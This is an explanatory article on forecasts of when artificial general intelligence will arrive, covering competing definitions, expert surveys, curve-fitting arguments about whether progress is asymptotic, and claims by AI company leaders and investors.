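# Timelines to artificial general intelligence and the argument that progress is asymptotic

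## What AGI, a timeline and an asymptotic curve are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across the full range of cognitive tasks, including reasoning, language, planning and learning a new job. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach that threshold or another stated one. Published timelines range from "already here" to "not for decades". Forecasters disagree partly about how fast AI is improving and whether the improvement can last, but much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of AGI.

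Artificial general intelligence (AGI) was first the name of a research field. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company Google DeepMind, describes its origin in the company's podcast interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025). The researcher Ben Goertzel was planning a book about machines that could do many different things, when a typical AI system did only one, such as playing poker. Legg suggested putting the word "general" in the name. People online then started asking when AGI would arrive, using the term for a kind of machine, but Legg had never said what would count as one. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains that as machines kept struggling to handle objects, common definitions dropped physical skills and narrowed to what a person can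 do at a computer with an internet connection.

### How language models are trained

Most of the evidence about AGI now concerns large language models. These are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic governed by billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first train the network to predict text by having it assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a passage. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually follows more likely. After this pre-training on trillions of tokens, the network can continue almost any text sensibly, which requires grammar, factual knowledge and some ability to reason. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's 2023 interview *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg argued that a good enough sequence predictor already solves much of the problem of building a general agent.

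Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and the training algorithm makes the better-rated ones more likely. The scores can come from human preferences or, in fields such as mathematics, from a program that checks the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the second variant as using no human feedback. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that a model trained with simple scoring rules began to check and reconsider its own reasoning without being programmed to. The same model showed no large improvement over its predecessor on software engineering benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from this later training and from extra computation at the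 time of use, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger models with more data and computing power. A single curve of AI progress therefore combines gains from different methods.

### Three definitions of AGI

Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, defines AGI by the highest human achievements. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) transcribes Hassabis's statement at Davos in January 2026 that AGI must show all the cognitive capabilities humans have, "and I mean all". Solving a conjecture would not be enough, because great mathematicians also come up with conjectures. The system would have to be capable of creating a new theory of physics, as Einstein did, and a new genre of art. Hassabis also includes physical intelligence, with elite athletes as the example. Marcus, a persistent critic of the industry's forecasts, shares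 this definition and agrees with the estimate of five to ten years that Hassabis gave at Davos, but rejects the date of about 2030 that Hassabis gave a few months later.

Legg's "minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can at least do the cognitive things people can typically do. The bar is there because a lower one would admit machines that fail at things anyone would expect a person to do, and a much higher one would exclude many people. Minimal AGI does not have to invent a successor to quantum theory, for example, because people can't typically do that. Legg reserves "full AGI" for a system that covers the whole spectrum of human cognition, including extraordinary feats, and "artificial superintelligence" for a system far beyond that.

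Legg also proposes a test in two phases. First, the system takes a large set of tasks, perhaps thousands, on which typical human performance is known. Failing any one of them fails the whole test, so strength in one area cannot make up for weakness in another. If the system passes, a team of people with full access to its internal workings gets a month or two to look for a cognitive task that people can typically do and the system cannot. If they find none, Legg would call the system AGI for most practical purposes.

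Surveys of researchers use a third notion, "high-level machine intelligence", which is reached when unaided machines "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey that asked AI researchers about it in autumn 2023. Respondents were told to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption.

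The three definitions do not have a strict order of difficulty. A machine that equalled every human mind and body at a thousand times the cost of human workers would satisfy Hassabis's definition but fail the survey's, which includes price. Read literally, the survey definition may be the hardest of the three, since "every task" includes both theoretical physics and plumbing. Respondents probably did not read it literally. The same survey asked others about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. This change of wording moved the date for a 50% chance from 2047 to 2116, even though an occupation is little more than a set of tasks. Grace and colleagues could not explain the 69-year gap, but one of their guesses is that "occupations" made people think of physical work and "tasks" did not.

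Definitions of AGI vary even within Google DeepMind. The company's paper *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Legg, uses "AGI" for a system at the median human level on *most* cognitive tasks. Under Legg's own test, a system would fail if it had a single gap in its abilities. Legg says that people who give very different dates for AGI are often using different definitions, and that in some cases they expect the same events.

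### One model against many tests

These differences began to matter in practice in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. Neither specified a definition or a test. A week after the release, the AGI Society, which promotes research on general intelligence, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), which compares Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing. The paper starts from the observation that there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI.

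The tests it collects have little in common. To pass Turing's Imitation Game, a machine must converse in a way that a judge cannot tell from a human's. To pass the Lovelace Test, it must create something that its designers cannot explain by the machine's design. In the coffee test, a robot must enter a stranger's house and make a pot of coffee. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage listed ten very different tasks and agreed to treat success on eight as strong evidence of generality.

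Astra's scores also vary widely. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a set of multi-step office workflows. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles, it scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the set-up. For the Imitation Game and the Lovelace Test, the AGI Society could cite evidence only from earlier GPT models. It also declined to credit Astra with OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, because a stronger internal model found the proof and Astra only formalised and checked it. A company's models may together be able to do things that no single model can.

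According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, the Society concluded that the published evidence does not yet show that Astra is AGI. This does not establish that Astra falls short, because nobody has run comparable tests on it for some of the proposed abilities.

Other definitions give different answers. The consultancy Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* counts Astra as AGI at the lowest of four stages, which it describes as a system that acts effectively within a specific domain, under close supervision, on connected tasks lasting days. This is a generous use of the word "general", which Legg chose to exclude systems confined to one domain. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable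 work". Astra's score of 41.4% on office workflows makes it hard to claim that it meets this definition. The survey definition excludes Astra more clearly, because a language model cannot do physical work such as wiring a house.

Legg said it was premature to declare AGI, CNA reported in *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. In October, Hassabis still put it two to three years away, according to *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026). All these people had access to much the same scores. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh doubts that there will ever be a single test for AGI, because it would have to test generality.

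### A timeline is a probability distribution

Even with the definition fixed, "AGI in 2040" is an incomplete forecast. A full timeline gives, for every year t, the probability F(t) that AI crosses the threshold by then. F starts near zero and never falls, and the median is the year it reaches 50%. The business magazine Inc. Russia reported in November 2026 that Legg gives a 65% chance of minimal AGI before 2028, which is one point on such a curve. Hassabis's "two to three years" is a window without a probability.

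Each respondent gave Grace and colleagues three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a smooth rising curve, the cumulative gamma distribution, to each person's three points and then averaged the curves across people. For high-level machine intelligence, the average reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. A government deciding whether to prepare now needs the 10% figure at least as much as the median, and can't work it out from the median alone. Another timeline with the same median could have almost all its probability between 2040 and 2055, which would justify waiting.

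Averaging forecasts can also hide disagreement within a group. Suppose half the group is certain AGI will arrive in 2030 and the other half is certain it will arrive in 2080. The average curve jumps to 50% in 2030 and stays there until 2080, so any year in between is a valid median, even though nobody in the group expects AGI to arrive then. A timeline may also include some probability that AGI never arrives. A forecaster who puts that probability at 45% can still report a median, and it will look like an ordinary late date.

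The format of a survey's questions also affects its forecasts. In the 2023 survey, half the respondents were given fixed probabilities and asked for years, and their median forecast for high-level machine intelligence was 17 years ahead. The other half were given fixed years and asked for probabilities, which produced a median of 34 years ahead. Genewein and colleagues add a mathematical reason to distrust a single date. When growth compounds, a small error in the growth rate becomes an enormous error a decade later, so the mean or median may be of little use to a decision-maker.

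### Three curves

Many timelines come from plotting some measure of AI against time, extending the curve, and reading off when it crosses a threshold. The date depends heavily on which family of curves the forecaster uses.

Exponential growth has the formula

y = y₀ · e^(rt)

where y₀ is the starting value, r the growth rate and e about 2.718. Equal periods multiply y by equal factors, and y doubles every ln 2 / r units of time. Genewein and colleagues use it for "effective compute", the world's AI computing power adjusted for better algorithms. They multiply yearly gains of 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from higher spending and 3 times from better algorithms, which makes 11.25, and round down to 10. Tenfold growth a year means a doubling about every 3.6 months. Exponential growth has no ceiling.

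The logistic curve does:

y = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

L is the asymptote, a level that the curve approaches without ever reaching. Far below L, the curve is almost exponential. Growth then accelerates less and less until the inflection point at t₀, where y is half of L, and slows down after that. The curve is shaped like a stretched S.

The saturating curve has a ceiling as well, but no early acceleration:

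y = L(1 − e^(−kt))

The curve's slope at any moment is k(L − y), which is proportional to the remaining distance to the limit L, so the curve is steepest at the start. Every equal period closes the same fraction of the remaining distance, so each gain is smaller than the one before.

The table gives an invented example with a ceiling of 100. The exponential doubles at every step, the logistic curve grows at nearly the same rate at first, and the saturating curve closes a fifth of the remaining gap to the ceiling at each step.

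| Step | Exponential | Logistic | Saturating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.9 | 36 |
| 4 | 16 | 13.9 | 59 |
| 6 | 64 | 39.3 | 73.8 |
| 8 | 256 | 72.1 | 83.2 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91.2 | 89.3 |

Up to step 4, the exponential and logistic columns are close enough that ordinary measurement error could hide the difference. Someone at that point could not tell from the data whether a ceiling exists or where it is. The saturating column looks different from the first step. A stretch of accelerating progress therefore counts against a saturating curve but is consistent with a logistic one. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions in finite systems to eventually bend even the fastest growth into an S-curve, and they regard the point at which this would happen to AI as unknown.

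A ceiling alone does not yield a late date. What counts is where the ceiling lies relative to the threshold. If H is the level that qualifies as AGI, a saturating curve reaches it at

t = (1/k) · ln(L / (L − H))

provided that H is below L. With the numbers in the table, a threshold of 90 takes about 10 steps, 99 takes about 21, and 99.9 takes about 31. A threshold of 100 takes forever. Near the ceiling, a tiny disagreement about the height of L or H turns into decades of disagreement about the date, or into "never".

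Plotting progress toward AGI requires a quantity for the vertical axis, and general intelligence may not be one. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because abilities trade off against each other. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but plan badly. Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined a universal score as an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks weighted more heavily. This score cannot be computed exactly, so charts of AI progress use substitutes. A substitute such as the percentage of correct answers cannot exceed 100, even if the underlying ability keeps improving.

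The asymptotic argument is that progress toward AGI follows a flattening curve, with each gain smaller than the last, and that AGI is therefore decades away if it comes at all.

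## When researchers and AI developers expect AGI

The asymptotic argument implies that AGI is decades away. AI researchers gave similar timelines in the latest large surveys, with a 50% chance of AGI by dates ranging from 2042 to the late 2050s. Several leaders of AI companies expect AGI before 2030, and two have said it is already here. But researchers' estimates have moved much earlier over the past decade, and AI has progressed faster than predicted in most of the short-term forecasts whose dates have passed.

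### Four rounds of one survey

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run much the same survey four times since 2016. The group asks researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when they expect a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, which covers every task. It asks separately about full automation of labour, which covers every occupation.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first round of the survey, which included 352 researchers from two conferences. The 2023 round, by Grace and colleagues, included 2,778 researchers from six venues. Of these, 1,714 answered the question on high-level machine intelligence and 774 answered the one on full automation. AI Impacts held the newest round in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a news report by the Hungarian outlet Portfolio,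 AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and 2,052 people responded. It kept 1,580 of these respondents after removing people it had invited by mistake.

| Survey round | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

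Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected high-level machine intelligence in 45 years, while those surveyed at the end of 2024 expected it in 18. Eight years of that difference are due to the passage of time, and the other 19 are due to researchers moving their forecasts earlier. Thirteen of those 19 years came between the 2022 and 2023 survey rounds, a period that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

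Grace and colleagues found that the wider choice of venues in 2023 had no notable effect on opinion, so it does not explain the jump. Forecasts for particular tasks also changed too little to explain it. Of the 32 tasks in both rounds, 21 were forecast earlier and 11 later, and the average shift was one year. Respondents expected most of these tasks within a decade, so the dates had less room to move. Even so, the expected wait for machines that can do everything fell by about a third, far more than the task forecasts suggest. Respondents seem to have revised their general outlook more than their view of any particular skill.

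Most respondents in 2023 also reported that progress in their own area, where they had worked for a median of five years, had been faster in the second half of their time there than in the first. On a saturating curve, progress would have slowed instead, although the reports would fit a logistic curve that had not yet reached its inflection point.

The series is an imperfect guide to what the field thinks. Only about one in ten of those invited in 2024 replied. AI Impacts thinks its sample has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences it draws on. Those researchers see new models first, and if they share their employers' expectations, the survey dates are somewhat later than the field as a whole expects. The answers were also more than 18 months old when published, so they predate the models of 2025 and 2026.

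AI researchers disagree about timelines more than an average date suggests. In 2023, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the rest. Individual forecasts varied widely, yet only 10% of those asked thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher.

### How wording moves the date

In every round, respondents put full automation of labour more than half a century after high-level machine intelligence. Besides the guess about physical work, Grace and colleagues offer several explanations. The instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption appeared only in the question about tasks. Before the question about occupations, respondents dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job likely to be among the last automated. Thinking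 through hard cases may have led them to give a later final date. Some people may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the instructions covered only feasibility.

Asked which jobs would be among the last to be automated, respondents most often named their own kind of work, "Computer and Mathematical", with 91 answers, ahead of the sciences with 77 and health care with 56. Their task forecasts show the same pattern. They expected a machine to be able to install the wiring in a new home in 17 years, write a high-quality machine-learning paper in 19, prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals in 22, and solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics in 27. AI solved such a problem within three years, with OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, while electricians still wire new homes, so the respondents were wrong about the order as well as the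 dates.

The forecasts are also hard to reconcile with one another. The 27 years for an open mathematical problem is longer than the same survey's 24 years for machines that beat human workers at *every* task. Individual respondents may not have contradicted themselves, because AI Impacts asks different random groups different questions. But the inconsistency means that the survey has no single underlying date for human-level AI. The trend in the forecasts is more informative than the dates themselves, because the wording of the question about high-level machine intelligence has stayed the same and the forecast date has moved earlier each time.

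Comparisons between surveys are riskier because their definitions can differ. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median expert forecast of a 50% chance around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. It asked about machines that could carry out *most* human professions at least as well as a typical human. This is a much lower bar than the one in the newest AI Impacts round, which asked about machines that could do every task more cheaply than humans. The closeness of that round's 2042 forecast to the earlier dates therefore doesn't show that expert opinion has not changed in ten years. Even a specialist review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), mistakenly attributes the easier definition to the 2023 survey.

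### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

More recent answers come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, along with "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting geopolitical events. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey round held from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

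Its unusually exact definition of AGI requires a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the occupation's economically useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. Panellists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that such a system exists. They then gave the year in which they would expect this, if it happens.

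The median expert put the probability at 80%. Given that it happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 figure is therefore conditional, and the unconditional median would be later. With an 80% chance overall, the total probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That is halfway between the 50% mark in 2050 and the 75% mark in 2065, or about 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from separate questions, but comparing 2050 directly with the AI Impacts dates would make the panel seem to expect AGI sooner than it does.

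In most respects the panel's definition is easier to satisfy than the one AI Impacts uses. It excludes physical work, permits failure on a tenth of tasks and allows a higher price. But the panel gave a later date, even though AI had progressed for another 16 months by then. Part of the difference may come from requiring a majority of panellists to agree, which adds the time it takes to persuade them. The rest must reflect who is on the panel or how the question works, and nobody has worked out how much each contributes.

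The panel's short-term forecasts were soon out of date. One question was about the longest software task that an AI model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The record was 1.5 hours when the round opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the round closed, the evaluation organisation METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours. The median expert gave a 50% chance that a model would reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave the same chance by 2028.

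Opinions about AI's importance have shifted less than this pace might suggest. The Institute has twice asked panellists to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among those who answered both times, the average rating rose over nine months from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. In the 2026 round, experts gave a 35% chance that AI's impact would reach one of the top two levels by 2040, so many of them expect a transformation at least as large as agriculture's well before their own median date for AGI.

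### Whether current methods are enough

In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to yield AGI. This result fits the asymptotic argument better than any other survey result, because it suggests that most researchers think today's methods have a ceiling. But it doesn't include a date for AGI, and people who expect a ceiling may also expect somebody to find a way past it soon.

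In a poll from October 2026, the news outlet Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52.4% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 26.2% said current methods might be enough, and 19.4% said they are enough. In the same poll, 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five. These last three groups make up 66% of respondents. Since 66% and 52.4% add up to 118.4%, at least 18% of respondents must believe both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it already exists or will within five years.

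The poll is small, and it defines AGI fairly generously, as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks outside its training. Its percentages could easily be off by ten points, and people who answer online polls about AI may not be typical researchers. The overlap is still large enough to show that people can doubt current methods and expect AGI soon. The asymptotic argument implies a late date only if the ceiling also applies to whatever researchers invent next.

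### What company leaders and their critics expect

Hassabis has shortened his estimate quickly. In January 2026 he expected AGI in five to ten years, or between 2031 and 2036. A few months later he expected it in about 2030, and in October he expected it in two to three years, or between late 2028 and late 2029. Over those nine months, the near end of his range moved more than two years earlier and the far end more than six. The change is striking because Hassabis uses one of the most demanding definitions of AGI. If he has kept to that definition, his forecast is far more aggressive than Legg's.

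Legg's forecast has changed much less. In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028. In November 2026, he gave minimal AGI a 65% chance before 2028. Minimal AGI is easier to reach than AGI as Hassabis defines it, so Legg and Hassabis could both be right, with minimal AGI arriving in 2027 and Hassabis's version a year or two later.

The claims that AGI has arrived are harder to assess because Brockman and Huang attached no test to them. Reports also differ on how firm Brockman's claim was. In a Bloomberg article that the Greek site Insider.gr carried in September, he only hints that GPT-6 Astra may mark the start of the AGI era. Both executives gain commercially if customers believe AGI is here, because Brockman's company sells the model and Huang's sells the chips it runs on. That is a reason to give their word less weight than a test result, though it doesn't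 make them wrong.

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI first automates all coding and then develops into superintelligence, both in 2027. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the scenario represented the single most likely date in the group's timeline (the mode), not the median. AI timelines usually have a long tail of late dates, which makes the median later than the mode. People nevertheless often take the title as the group's central forecast.

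In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario's measurable predictions for 2025 with what happened. In February 2026, they estimated that AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted speed. At that rate, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected it to take longer because growth in computing power and staff would slow, though they had not yet accounted for the help AI might give to AI research. In July, they added that newer data pointed to about 75%.

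The end of 2027 was about 33 months after the scenario's publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 33 months become 51, which moves the date to mid-2029. At 75%, they become 44, which moves it to the end of 2028. In October, Todd cited a further update from the project with a range of 70% to 90%.

Marcus thinks that all such forecasts are too early. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he calls projections of imminent AGI "widely off the mark" and argues that people who warned that AGI was close did damage by giving the AI companies free publicity and persuading governments that language models were vital to national survival. Marcus's own estimate is five to ten years, the same as Hassabis gave in January, which would put AGI after the end of this decade.

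Even so, a range of 2031 to 2036 is early compared with the surveys' forecasts. Marcus, the industry's best-known critic, expects AGI, under a very demanding definition, more than a decade before the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expects a system that only has to do office work and other non-physical jobs. In October, the near ends of Marcus's and Hassabis's ranges were only about two years apart. The anonymous survey respondents offer more support than Marcus does for the view that AGI is decades away.

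### How earlier forecasts have fared

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI until AGI arrives or the predicted date passes. Forecasts of benchmark results, revenue and mathematical discoveries can be checked sooner, and Todd compared a collection of them with actual progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as developments they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

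The table gives some of Todd's comparisons. LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of competitive programming problems, and annualised revenue is a full year's revenue at the current rate.

| Measure | Who forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Task length at 80% reliability | Most forecasters | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in spring 2026 |
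| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had predicted higher scores than most of the panel on both benchmarks, but his predictions were still far too low. Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would have revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was running at about $65 billion a year.

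Forecasters were most wrong about mathematics. In the December 2024 survey by AI Impacts, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI model's proof for one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, about 28 years ahead of that estimate. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel disagreed widely in 2025, with one quarter putting the chance by 2040 at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, was one of the few people to foresee the breakthroughs, in a July 2025 forecast that Marcus called "pure fantasy".

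Todd gives two reasons for underestimating AI progress. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. Many of Todd's forecasts fell between the old and new trends, but the faster trend continued. Todd also tended to think in percentage points. Near the bottom of an S-curve, scores grow by roughly equal factors, so a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a later rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a two-point gain and expects another two points will badly underestimate the next gain.

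The optimists look less accurate by other measures. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, only one had come true, a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and the prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would write 90% of code by then. The Ledger counts a prediction as a miss if it has not come true by its date, while Todd treats one that comes true a year late as nearly right. The Ledger's five settled predictions are also a very small sample, selected for boldness.

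Most forecasters, including Todd, expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and it has not had one. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, the commentator Hanania separates the prediction that AI will improve very fast, which has come true, from the prediction that it will transform the world, which has not so far. Definitions of AGI that refer to jobs and costs involve both AI's capabilities and its economic effects, so a good record on benchmarks is only partial evidence about them.

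Todd's results are a good reason to distrust a late date for AGI that rests only on expert medians, because the same kinds of expert have just underestimated AI on many questions. But the questions are not independent. The same faster trend lies behind nearly all of them, so a forecaster who misjudged it would be wrong about mathematics, coding and task length together. The misses are therefore closer to one large error than to many separate ones. Todd also has a stake in the results, having argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility.

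The scores are also no evidence of whether progress has a ceiling. If progress follows a logistic curve, cautious forecasters will underestimate it year after year on the steep part before the inflection point, and may overestimate it afterward. Short-term accuracy does not even indicate forecasters' long-term views. Superforecasters were less accurate than experts about the past 18 months, yet their median date for AGI is three years earlier.

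The researcher Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors* estimated how much computation it would take to train an AGI, using comparisons such as the computing capacity of the human brain. It then projected when developers would have that much, given growth in computing power and better algorithms, and arrived at a range centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges that most of the premises have held up, since AI did improve largely through more computation, but that the date now looks about twenty years too late. By 2022, Cotra had already moved the date to 2040.

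Both can be true because the method calculates the wait by dividing the number of tenfold increases in effective computation still needed by the number developers achieve each year. If AGI needs a trillion times more effective computation than today's models, that is twelve tenfold increases. These would take 24 years at a rate of one every two years, or 12 years at one a year.

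## What investors say about AGI and what market prices imply

Unlike survey respondents, investors can lose a great deal of money if they are wrong about when AGI will arrive. Some investors say that AGI is already here and others doubt that it will ever come, and their opinions tend to favor their own investments. Spending on AI is enormous, but it could make sense even if AGI were unlikely. Long-term interest rates suggest that investors as a group are not confident of explosive economic growth within 30 years, although economists disagree about how much one can infer from these rates.

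### Investors who expect AGI soon

In January 2026 Pat Grady and Sonya Huang, partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, declared that AGI "is here, now". Their post, *2026: This is AGI*, defines it as "the ability to figure things out", which requires knowledge, reasoning and the ability to keep trying until something works. They say that pre-training supplied the knowledge by 2022, that reasoning models followed in late 2024, and that coding agents met the last requirement when they started working for long stretches, only a few weeks before the post.

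In their main example, a startup founder asks an agent to find someone to run relations with software developers. The agent starts with job titles on LinkedIn, which don't show who is good at the work. It then looks for popular conference talks on YouTube, checks the speakers' Twitter accounts and looks for signs that any of them might want to leave their job. After 31 minutes it has one name and a draft email.

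This is a much weaker standard than the definitions researchers use. Grady and Huang don't specify which things an AGI must figure out or how often it must succeed, and they admit that agents still lose track of what they are doing and sometimes confidently take the wrong approach. An agent with even one such gap would fail Legg's test. Grady and Huang also say that, as investors, they have no authority to offer a technical definition.

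Their forecast contradicts the asymptotic argument. METR has found that the length of task agents can complete doubles about every seven months. They extend that trend and conclude that agents will reliably do a day of expert work by 2028, a year of it by 2034 and a century of it by 2037. They give no reason why the doubling should last that long, but the early part of the projection has been too low. In January they estimated that agents could reliably complete tasks of about 30 minutes, and by May METR had measured 3.1 hours at 80% reliability.

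Sequoia makes its money from stakes in startups, and the post ends by urging founders to build products around such agents. The firm is competing hard for AI deals, and The Information's *Sequoia Capital Goes All Out on AI Under New Leaders* describes its "all-out charm offensive" around a funding round at the AI chip company Etched. Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment group SoftBank also has a financial interest in AI. According to *Alan’s conservative countdown to AGI*, Son said that AGI was "coming very, very soon" in January 2025, when SoftBank and its partners launched Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI data centres. In Todd's scoring, company leaders, who also profit from optimism, were only slightly too optimistic, so a financial interest is a reason for caution but doesn't make a forecast worthless.

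### Casado's argument that the world is too costly to simulate

Martin Casado, a general partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), doubts that AI will ever become general in the way Grady and Huang describe. He explained why in a 2024 podcast interview with Nathan Labenz, Cognitive Revolution's *AI Safety Regulations*, drawing on his work on physics simulations at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory.

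The physical world is nonlinear, so tiny differences can grow until a forecast is useless. Physicists can know the rules of a system and still lack the computing power to predict it. When a dense liquid lies on top of a lighter one, for instance, they know roughly what the mixing will look like but can't predict the details. Casado argues that a machine acting in the physical world must simulate that world, and that AI is an inefficient way to do so because it has to find the rules in data before it can apply them. He therefore expects AI to keep making progress on the problem without ever solving it.

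Labenz replied that people don't simulate the universe either. They look at their surroundings, consider what they want and choose a reasonable next step, and a machine that did this better than people would be more capable than they are. This seems right, because if the difficulty of simulation ruled out general intelligence in machines, it would rule it out in humans too. Physics limits how far ahead anyone can predict, but that is no reason to think the limit for machines is below the human level.

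Casado answered that a machine acting in the physical world must simulate it, for example to deal with a thrown rock. But people deal with thrown rocks by rough prediction, and a machine could do the same. Earlier in the interview, Casado had argued separately that people, unlike language models, can reduce an unmanageable world to useful concepts, such as "rock" or "tree". People write these concepts down, and models learn the structure already in the text. This argument doesn't depend on how much computation a simulation would take. Labenz offered a counterexample, a model trained on raw DNA sequences that seems to have formed concepts nobody taught it. Casado agreed that models can do this within a specialised field, but not that the ability would carry over to other fields.

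Casado also argues that the world is "heavy-tailed", meaning that most kinds of situation are rare even though most events are routine. For example, a chatbot might answer 90% of a company's IT requests, but if nearly all of those are password resets, people may still have to handle half of the different kinds of problem. He thinks self-driving cars show the same pattern, since by his estimate they still cost about three times as much to operate as an Uber after 20 years and nearly $100 billion of investment.

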